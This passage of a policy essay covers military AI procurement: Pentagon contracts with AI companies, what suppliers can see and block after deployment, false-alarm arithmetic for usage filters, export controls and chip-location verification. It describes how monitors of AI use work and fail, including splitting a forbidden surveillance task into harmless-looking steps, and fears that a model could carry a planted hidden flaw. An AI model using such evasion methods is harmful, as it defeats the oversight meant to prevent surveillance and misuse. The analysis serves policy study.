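Tillipman argues more broadly that contracts are the wrong place to settle these questions. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract", in which the rules on surveillance and lethal force come from deals between the Pentagon and individual companies. These deals bind only the parties and can change without public debate. Procurement law exists to help the government buy things at a fair price, not to determine when the armed forces may watch citizens. The administration is also cutting back the standard procurement rules, which leaves even more to negotiation.

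The OpenAI deal supports her description. The parties negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later called it "rushed" and said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". They rewrote the surveillance clause after a user boycott and an open letter from employees of OpenAI and Google, and Altman announced the new wording by posting an internal memo on X. Axios reported at the time that the two sides had agreed to the language but not yet signed it.

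The episode also shows that contracts can be changed quickly. The contract amendment dealt with purchased data within three days of the announcement, which is faster than legislatures usually move. Laws such as the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, apply whatever a contract contains, so a clause can only add to their protection. A company that waits for Congress before setting any limits will supply its model without them in the meantime.

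But the parties could remove a clause they added in three days just as quickly, perhaps in a document that the government then classifies. Other companies' contracts also don't necessarily include the same protection. Google signed almost two months after OpenAI had published its amendment, yet the reported terms of Google's contract contain nothing as specific about purchased data. The contractual protection for an American whose phone records the Pentagon buys therefore depends on which company's model the analyst uses.

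## Seeing and stopping forbidden uses after deployment

The supplier of an AI model can object to an analyst's forbidden search only after finding out about it. Tillipman argues that enforcement of these deals depends less on their terms than on the technical controls a supplier keeps once its model is running in a government system or on another company's platform. The supplier has to see enough of the customer's work to recognise a forbidden use, and it needs a way to stop that use without cutting off everything else. Military customers have reasons to refuse suppliers both that visibility and that control.

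### Where the model runs

The table shows the usual position under five arrangements. A contract can improve that position, especially in a government cloud or on a contractor's platform, where the parties have the most to negotiate.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Requests, answers and account details, unless it has promised not to look | A single request, a single user or the whole account |
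| A government cloud | Whatever the contract lets it log, perhaps only the volume of use | Requests, if it runs the filters; otherwise only the supply of new versions |
| A prime contractor's platform | What the contractor agrees to pass on | Usually nothing directly, though it can ask the contractor to act |
| An isolated classified network | Nothing from outside; some of the work, if it has cleared staff inside | Nothing after installation, unless it runs filters there |
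| A device in the field | Nothing while the device is disconnected | Only what the model's own refusals prevent |

Often both a contractor and an isolated network separate a supplier from its military users. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reached some military users through Palantir's software on classified networks. Even in its own cloud, a supplier may see little of how its services are used, because companies often promise business customers not to read their content. Microsoft kept such a promise when it reviewed an Israeli military customer's use of its services.

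Forbidden uses are hardest to detect and stop on devices in the field. A supplier could issue a licence that expires unless the device reconnects, but an army would be unwise to rely on a drone whose software might lapse during a battle. The model's trained refusals would still work unless someone with access to the weights removed them by fine-tuning.

### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The fullest public account of what a supplier can do inside a classified system comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its order of 27 August that Anthropic had no means of doing either.

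Anthropic has no role in deployment after it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. It can't see the prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records for them. The installed model doesn't learn or change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The court therefore regards the company's usage limits as purely contractual.

These facts come from declarations by two Anthropic executives, and the company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government controls the systems and offered no evidence to the contrary. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could tamper with a running model and argued instead that a future model might arrive with a hidden flaw.

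The court answered that the Pentagon tests each new model on prompts that imitate its real work, and decides when to install it. This is only partly reassuring, because tests can miss planted behaviour. But they can miss it in other companies' models too, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs. The order did not end the wider dispute, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government won in a different court on 25 September.

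Anthropic's lack of access helped it answer the charge of sabotage, but it also leaves the company unable to enforce its limits. If a supplier keeps an off switch, the customer has to worry about losing the model during a battle, but without one the supplier has to take the customer's word that it is respecting the limits. A supplier that can monitor use but not interfere would be less of a threat to the customer. Claude Gov already produces risk scores, and a contract could let a reviewer with security clearance read them and investigate the high ones without being able to stop requests.

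### OpenAI's filters and engineers

OpenAI says it has kept the kind of control that Anthropic lacks. Its models for the Pentagon's classified networks run in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update. Such filters typically include classifiers, smaller models that read a request or an answer and estimate how likely it is to fall into a forbidden category. If that estimate passes a threshold, the system can block the request, warn the user or alert a person.

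OpenAI can change a classifier without retraining the main model, so it could respond to a new kind of misuse fairly quickly. Anthropic would have to replace Claude Gov to respond. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

The company also relies on staff with security clearance. Its cleared engineers work alongside government staff, and it says that cleared safety researchers will stay "in the loop". Someone working beside the users may notice things that a classifier can't, such as how an answer is used after the model produces it. But the contract amendment that The Intercept obtained assigns the engineers to help government employees install and use the system, and the published extracts don't mention inspecting what those employees do.

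People with a security clearance may read only what their job requires on a classified network. An engineer who did see a forbidden use might also be unable to describe it to managers who lack clearance or to the public.

The contract's blacked-out section on "System Oversight" might resolve these doubts. The heading could refer to OpenAI's right to monitor the Pentagon's use or to the Pentagon's right to supervise OpenAI's filters. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over the other companies' contracts for classified networks, so its absence doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms.

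### When a filter blocks a lawful request

As Tillipman points out, OpenAI's published terms don't settle what happens if its filter stops a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. Hegseth opposed such interference by suppliers in his January memo, as did Trump in his June memorandum.

The Pentagon therefore probably has the stronger claim, unless the unpublished terms provide otherwise. But a working filter can still block the request before the dispute is settled. This reverses the order of an ordinary procurement dispute, in which the government acts first and the contractor complains afterwards. The company's advantage may be brief, because the user can send the request to another company's model and the Pentagon can press for a looser filter the next day.

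The parties could agree on a procedure beforehand. The filter might block a short list of requests and only record the others it flags. An officer of a certain rank could override a block immediately, and the system would log who did so and why. The government should hold the power to override, because no commander will want to wait for a software company to answer the phone. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line.

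### The arithmetic of false alarms

A filter that watches a very large organisation will mostly raise false alarms, even if it is accurate. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff have used GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). (OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives a figure of 3 million, which is probably the number with access.)

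The other figures in this example are assumptions. Each of the 1.3 million users sends five prompts a day, and all the prompts pass through one filter. Ten of each day's prompts are forbidden, and the filter catches nine of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted prompts.

1.3 million × 5 = 6.5 million prompts a day

6.5 million × 0.1% ≈ 6,500 false alarms

9 ÷ (6,500 + 9) ≈ 0.14%, or roughly one true alarm in 700

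If each alarm took five minutes to check, a day's alarms would keep 68 reviewers busy for eight hours. Each reviewer would find a forbidden use about once every seven or eight working days, and could easily get into the habit of clearing every alarm.

A slower second check would help. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real ones, people would have to review only 73 alarms a day, about one in nine of them real. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two classifiers trained on similar examples may well make the same ones.

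Monitoring a smaller group also raises the chance that a flagged prompt is forbidden. Suppose 500 targeting analysts send 20 prompts each, and ten of those 10,000 prompts are forbidden. Suppose also that the filter wrongly flags 5% of their permitted prompts, because these resemble forbidden ones much more closely than payroll questions do.

| Assumed case | Prompts a day | False alarms | Forbidden uses caught | Share of alarms that are true |
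|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.3 million portal users | 6.5 million | 6,500 | 9 of 10 | 1 in 723 |
| 500 targeting analysts | 10,000 | 500 | 9 of 10 | 1 in 57 |

Five or six reviewers could handle the analysts' alarms, but each analyst would have a prompt wrongly flagged about once a day, compared with about once every 200 days for an ordinary portal user. If the filter blocked flagged prompts instead of only recording them, it would most often obstruct the analysts, whose work is the most urgent.

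These figures also depend on the assumption that people type the prompts. SiliconANGLE reports that users of GenAI.mil have built hundreds of thousands of AI agents, and an agent may send many requests to carry out one instruction. If agents raised the portal's traffic tenfold, the same error rate would produce 65,000 false alarms a day.

### A question about the Venezuela raid

The reported uses of Claude in combat show how little a supplier may learn about the use of its model without monitoring. On 3 January 2026, American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that Claude had been used in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela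 raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Anthropic's technology had been used in the raid, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it meant to signal disapproval of any particular operation.

The court describes what seems to be the same episode but doesn't name the operation. An Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor, which supports the Pentagon's operations, about a use of Claude. The record doesn't establish whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the task was wrong or had some other concern. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael's memo still listed the questioning among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

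A supplier that can't see how its customer uses its technology has to ask, and the Pentagon took the question as a sign of disloyalty. Routine reporting would make such questions less provocative. For example, a contract could require the platform's owner to send the supplier a quarterly count of uses by category, without locations or names, so that the supplier wouldn't need to ask about a particular raid.

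### Claude in the Iran war

Claude's reported role in Iran was as part of Maven Smart System, a much larger targeting and command platform built by Palantir. The platform grew out of Project Maven, the programme Google left after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the platform puts information from many sources on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.

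Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator can select one and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or other weapon available to attack it. The operator can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

To use all this information, staff can question the platform's language models in ordinary words, give them documents to analyse or have them look for patterns in thousands of detections. Claude provided these functions when CSIS described the system in spring 2026. CSIS cites an anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The estimate does not cover how often the targets are correct.

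The war on Iran began on 28 February, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Planners had probably prepared many of the early targets in advance, so these rates don't measure how long anyone spent checking each target.

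On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports what Amodei told Bloomberg in June about the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, but he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision had been "obeyed here". These statements are hard to reconcile, as The Next Web notes. Amodei could know that the Pentagon's procedures required a human decision, but not whether anyone had followed them in Minab.

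No public evidence shows that Claude contributed to the strike. Science Friday, an American radio programme, cited reports that US officials thought AI was unlikely to blame. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

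If old data caused the error, Anthropic might have missed it even with full access to the prompts, because a request about a building that the database lists as a naval site looks proper to someone who has only the database's description.

Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had already moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The new suppliers will have the same difficulty following what happens on Maven unless they have negotiated better access.

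### What a prompt leaves out

The false-alarm calculation depends on a reviewer being able to tell whether a flagged prompt is forbidden. With a decision-support system, the reviewer often can't. Suppose an analyst asks, "Which vehicles near this building have not moved since Tuesday?" The answer could help choose a target, warn a convoy about a possible car bomb, or suggest that families still live there, which would be a reason to call off an attack. A reviewer would need to know who is asking, for what task, and what happens to the answer, and the prompt may contain none of this.

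Much of the relevant activity on Maven takes place outside the language model. An image-recognition model finds a vehicle, another algorithm ranks the available weapons, and the operator orders the strike through the platform's own controls. The language model may only have summarised some reports.

Knowing that a request came from Maven doesn't help much either. The platform also uses language models to help staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, which is closer to office work than to targeting. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the armed forces used to analyse data, so its traffic is likely to become more mixed.

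A user can also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, deliberately or not. One request might be to tidy a table of phone locations, another to match the locations to home addresses, and a third to sort the results by how often each phone visited a particular mosque. Each is ordinary data work, and only the sequence shows that someone is watching the congregation. To detect this, the supplier would have to store a user's requests and compare them over days or weeks. An intelligence agency would see those records as a security risk, since anyone who stole them would learn what the agency was investigating.

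Limits that require human judgment are even harder to check. A ranked list of targets contains the same words whether an officer spends an hour checking it or approves it at a glance. OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, is hard to check for the same reason. A classifier can detect a score but not whether an official considered anything else.

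Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned in The Next Web's report that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, raised a similar worry at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

Rubber-stamping would show in how long officers spent on each suggested target, how many they rejected and whether they opened the underlying pictures first. A platform like Maven could record all of this, because officers review and approve targets inside it, but the supplier of the language model can't. A supplier whose limit depends on human judgment would therefore learn more from monthly approval times and rejection rates than from the prompts, and the Pentagon could provide those figures without identifying any targets.

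## Controlling models, chips and drones after sale or release

A supplier can ask for monthly approval times only while the customer still needs something from it. Somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model or bought a drone in a shop may never need the maker again, so controlling these products depends mostly on licences and export law.

### Meta's licence and a Chinese military model

If a user breaks Llama's ban on military use, Meta can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Only Meta can enforce the ban, because the licence is an agreement between Meta and the user. Meta would have to discover the breach, show that the system was built from Llama, and find a court with power over whoever built it, which would be nearly impossible if the builder were a foreign army.

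Reuters reported such a case on 1 November 2024. Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. They called the result ChatBIT and designed it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised and that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. Both points may be right, but the case became known only because the researchers had described ChatBIT in an academic paper. A laboratory that did not publish could have done the same work unnoticed. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges it very likely that Chinese military intelligence tools have drawn on models from Meta and other foreign developers.

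Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced its exception for US national-security users. The timing is weak evidence that the report prompted the exception, since partnerships of that kind take more than a few days to arrange. Meta's terms now distinguished between approved and unapproved armed forces, but the unapproved ones had no reason to follow the terms.

Approval is also hard to take back. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights no longer depends on the vendor's policy, finances or staff. If Meta cancelled its exception, every installed copy would still work.

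### What other open-weight licences forbid

Most of Llama's competitors have stopped trying to forbid military use.

| Model and release date | Licence | Term on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Meta's own | Forbidden, with Meta's later exception for approved governments |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden "in any way" |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | MIT, a short standard licence | None |
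| Qwen3, April 2025 | Apache 2.0, another standard licence | None |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None, though users must obey the law |

DeepSeek dropped its ban on military use between two models released within a month of each other. OpenAI reviews military customers for its hosted services, but EdgeRunner could turn the open-weight gpt-oss-20b into a military model without asking for permission.

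The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, found that newer licences from some Chinese developers require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms are easier to enforce than limits on military use, because a developer has a much better chance of collecting money from a company that sells a popular product than of finding a weapons laboratory that uses its model.

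Even commercial users are hard to trace. The committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives. Inspecting each one for an hour would take one person about 50 working years, and would miss every version that its makers kept private.

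### What Chinese tenders reveal

Most of the later evidence comes from tenders, the notices in which an armed force invites firms to bid for work. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek. Private rather than state-owned firms won most of the contracts. The procurement site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of the total, but the site lists only some of what an army buys.

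The tasks range from office work to combat. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one request for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths, and another for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports a notice from May that named the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax model families. All had to run on an internal military network with no internet connection.

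A tender is evidence of what a buyer wants. The congressional investigators identified no live operation that used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. Cheung and Lau cite complaints from some Chinese military researchers that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles and that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. It is fairly safe to conclude that the PLA wants these models and is building with them, but much less safe to say how well the resulting systems work.

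Keeping a model closed doesn't entirely prevent this either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had collected answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and trained their own systems on them (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A supplier that notices can close the account but can't recall the answers already collected.

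### DJI's drones in Ukraine

In 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, found that physical goods were not easier to control, even though somebody has to carry each one across a border.

In March of that year, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block the drones Russian forces were using. DJI replied that it could not pick out individual drones. It offered a geofence, a software boundary that stops drones flying in a given area, but this would have applied to every DJI drone in Ukraine, including those Ukrainian soldiers relied on. Operators could also have evaded it by not updating the software. On 26 April, DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it opposed any use of its drones to cause harm.

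DJI's drones kept arriving through other sellers after its suspension. Using Russian customs records, The New York Times counted more than $12 million in Chinese drones and parts sold to Russia in the year after the invasion. Nearly 70 exporters shipped 26 brands, including DJI. The $12 million figure doesn't isolate DJI's share, and it leaves out anything volunteers carried across the border in their luggage. Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said in 2023 that his country was buying 60% of the world's output of Mavics, DJI's best-known model. Even if he exaggerated, the suspension didn't keep DJI's products out of the war, because the company could stop dealing with its own distributors but couldn't control everyone who bought from a shop in a third country.

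China's own armed forces have shown no more regard for DJI's position. McFaul and Bresnick mention PLA procurement documents that ask for DJI drones.

### Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

A Jetson is a small Nvidia computer that can run an image-recognition model without a connection. An attack drone needs this ability when the enemy is jamming its radio link. Nvidia describes one version, the Jetson Orin, as a low-cost product for civilian robots and machine vision, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026).

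On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin module killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports the findings of a New York Times investigation. People launched the drone towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final point of impact. The drone hit an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. Investigators could read its terrain maps and target list because the module was unencrypted.

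The account relies mainly on Ukrainian officials and experts, though Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that the modules in its photographs were Jetson Orins. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the report but declined to rate it without primary evidence.

Numbers are scarce. Jackson, a lawyer, searched Ukraine's public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons and found that nine of its 6,377 records name Nvidia. Each record describes a type of component in a type of weapon, so nine records could represent a dozen modules or thousands. The weapons include the V2U drone, which contains a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and the S-71M cruise missile. Ukrainian intelligence has said only that the module in the missile may indicate the use of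 AI.

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Jackson cites customs data, published by Reuters in 2024, showing that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. That figure covers all kinds of Nvidia products, but if a tenth of it was spent on modules at an assumed $500 each, it would have bought 3,520 of them.

### How an export check works

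Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, writes that the United States controls exports of AI accelerators, the large chips in data centres, but not hardware that can run a model locally. That is true for most destinations, but sanctions restrict shipments of such electronics to Russia. The difficulty is detecting modules that reach Russia through other countries.

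Suppose an American distributor receives an order for 400 Jetson modules from a trading company in Hong Kong. The check goes roughly as follows.

1. The distributor classifies the module on the control list, which describes goods by technical measures such as processing speed. Data-centre chips have a strict entry, and a Jetson falls under a milder one.
2. It looks up the destination. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, where this module would not normally need a licence.
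3. It compares everyone named in the order with lists of restricted users. The Entity List, for instance, includes the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. For advanced chips, location isn't enough: Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the requirement also follows the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent company.
4. It considers what the buyer will do with the goods. This is the end-use control. If the distributor knows that the modules will go into Chinese military equipment, it may need a licence even though the first three steps raised no objection.

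The fourth step depends on what the seller knows. Suppose the trading company has no technical staff, refuses the usual support and names a freight forwarder as the final recipient. Export officials call these signs red flags, and the distributor must stop and ask who will use the modules and for what. It can't protect itself by avoiding the answer. Under American rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance. If the doubts remain, the distributor should turn down the order or report the facts to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs these controls.

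In the EU, an exporter who knows that an unlisted item is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo must tell their national authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

However, each seller mainly checks its own customer. The Hong Kong company might sell to a factory in Shenzhen, which puts the module into a minicomputer for another trader. An American seller who later learns of an illegal shipment cannot legally service the goods or deal in them further, but has no way of getting them back.

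Nvidia plays down such leaks. In a Reuters investigation published by Taipei Times (2025), a spokesman said that the company cannot track individual resales, and that military use of restricted products without support, software or maintenance would be a "nonstarter". That last argument is somewhat persuasive for a data centre, which an army expects to run for years, but not for a drone that flies once.

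### Software that anyone can download

American export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has made available to the public without limits on passing it on, so Meta had no export duty to ask who was downloading Llama. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* finds that the EU's regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods, also exclude software that is "generally available to the public".

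In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a US control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, but not open ones. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

A developer's duties therefore depend on how it delivers the model.

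| What a US developer does | How US export rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users' requests from a server in the United States | Historically not an export, provided users can't download the software |
| Sends the weights privately to one foreign customer | An export, so the destination, the user and the use all matter |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Generally outside the rules |

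The least controllable kind of release thus receives the least supervision. There is a practical case for this, since an agency could not vet millions of downloads and a single copy abroad would defeat the purpose of vetting. American rules also would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own models, although the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

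### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until recently, a company that could not import an advanced chip could rent access to one over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power in this way fell outside the export rules. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA also sought to rent computing power. A July 2024 notice requested 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

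A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

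Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

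A data centre in a third country could therefore rent a Chinese company about 750 H100s without triggering this requirement. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly, but plenty for military fine-tuning. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could complete EdgeRunner's final training run in about seven hours, even on the upper estimate of the computation it required. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for only sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen.

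The rule is otherwise strict. It counts the combined capacity of data centres that work together as one, and it covers later changes of use. If an operator in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and then turns 1,000 H100s over to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence for the change. So would a new owner who had no part in the original purchase, whom a supplier's contract could hardly bind. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

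However, the test is the customer's nationality, not what the customer does, so it treats a Chinese missile institute and a Chinese supermarket chain the same way. McFaul and Bresnick offer a reason for such a broad test. They argue that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese state, develop the country's best models and the PLA then adopts them, so slowing the laboratories slows the PLA. If they are right, the government has good grounds for not trying to separate civilian from military users, but it is then restricting a country's industry rather than a military application.

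The US government doesn't apply that logic consistently. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule under which officials review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Sellers must meet conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

Enforcement is also patchy. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and South-East Asian intermediaries, and it maps the ownership of an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. BIS guidance from May 2026 let data centres that might hold unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice. The Reuters investigation found 35 patent applications from Chinese military and sanctioned universities that mentioned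 Nvidia's A100, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's substitute. Nvidia maintains that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs. The applications don't disprove that, but they suggest that researchers prefer American chips when they can get them.

### Chips that report on themselves

If paperwork can't track a chip, the chip might transmit data about itself. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes between checks on a chip's location, who is using it and for what purpose. Location is by far the easiest to check.

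Researchers at CSET favour locating a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer, as long as the chip signs its replies with a key that nobody can copy. CSET would add a small number of physical inspections.

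The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location-verification mechanisms on advanced chips before export. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that the bill was cleared for a vote of the full House in March 2026. The bill would save labour at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose resources Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls "extremely constrained". Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

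None of this reveals whether a chip is ranking military targets or insurance claims. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a more ambitious measure, sealing a second processor in with the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would report what the chip had done in a form others could verify, and could prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Two rival states could use such processors to check on each other.

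They would first have to trust it. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to standardise the design, watch the factories and keep a register of chips. Inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices and examine them closely. If they pick a share *p* of all devices, and a saboteur has tampered with *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one bad device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one device in a thousand is sampled, a batch of 1,000 bad chips has a 63% chance of being discovered, while a batch of 100 has less than a 10% chance. This sampling rate may be enough to stop a state from secretly training a huge model, but it offers little protection against the theft of a model, which Aarne and Petrie accept may require breaking only one device.

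The scheme would also extend to military AI, including sensitive sites and physical systems such as weapons. These are the most speculative cases. An air force would have to install a processor that its rivals had helped design in its own command network, and accept the risk that a hidden flaw could disable the network in a war. Suppliers already struggle to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones when they can read both, and a processor's record of calculations would contain even less information about their purpose. The scheme also focuses on the most powerful chips, so the module in the Molniya drone would probably have been exempt.

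### Which products stay within reach

Control lasts as long as the buyer keeps needing something that only the maker can provide.

| Product | What the buyer still needs | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the supplier's cloud | Every answer | Strong over accounts, weaker over purposes |
| Data-centre chips | Repairs, software, replacements | Some, over location and large customers, but not over purposes |
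| Consumer drones | Perhaps updates and spare parts | Weak, and likely to hit friend and enemy alike |
| Small AI modules | Nothing | Almost none; export checks add cost and delay |
| Open-weight models | Nothing | None in practice, beyond what the developer left out in training |

A maker of chip modules or open-weight models that objects to a military use has to act before sale or release. Nvidia could at least vet firms that order thousands of modules, but a developer of open weights can't vet anyone, so its only real decision is whether to publish them.

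## Cutting off a military user, wholly or in part

Companies that sell cloud storage, satellite links or fresh satellite pictures have more control than a maker of drones or open-weight models, because they can stop providing a service their customers need every day. The effect of stopping depends on what the supplier knows about the customer's work, how narrowly it can limit the cutoff, and whether the customer can switch to another supplier. The few public cases differ greatly in all three respects.

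### Google leaves Project Maven

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. The Pentagon wanted software to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage, and Google was helping to adapt its image-recognition tools. The company said the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". In April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned soon afterwards.

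The employees knew roughly what the software was for and objected to that purpose. Nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking a contract term, so Google had nothing to investigate. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. That gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement, and Google never had to switch anything off. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails that reached the press contained forecasts of much higher revenue from later work.

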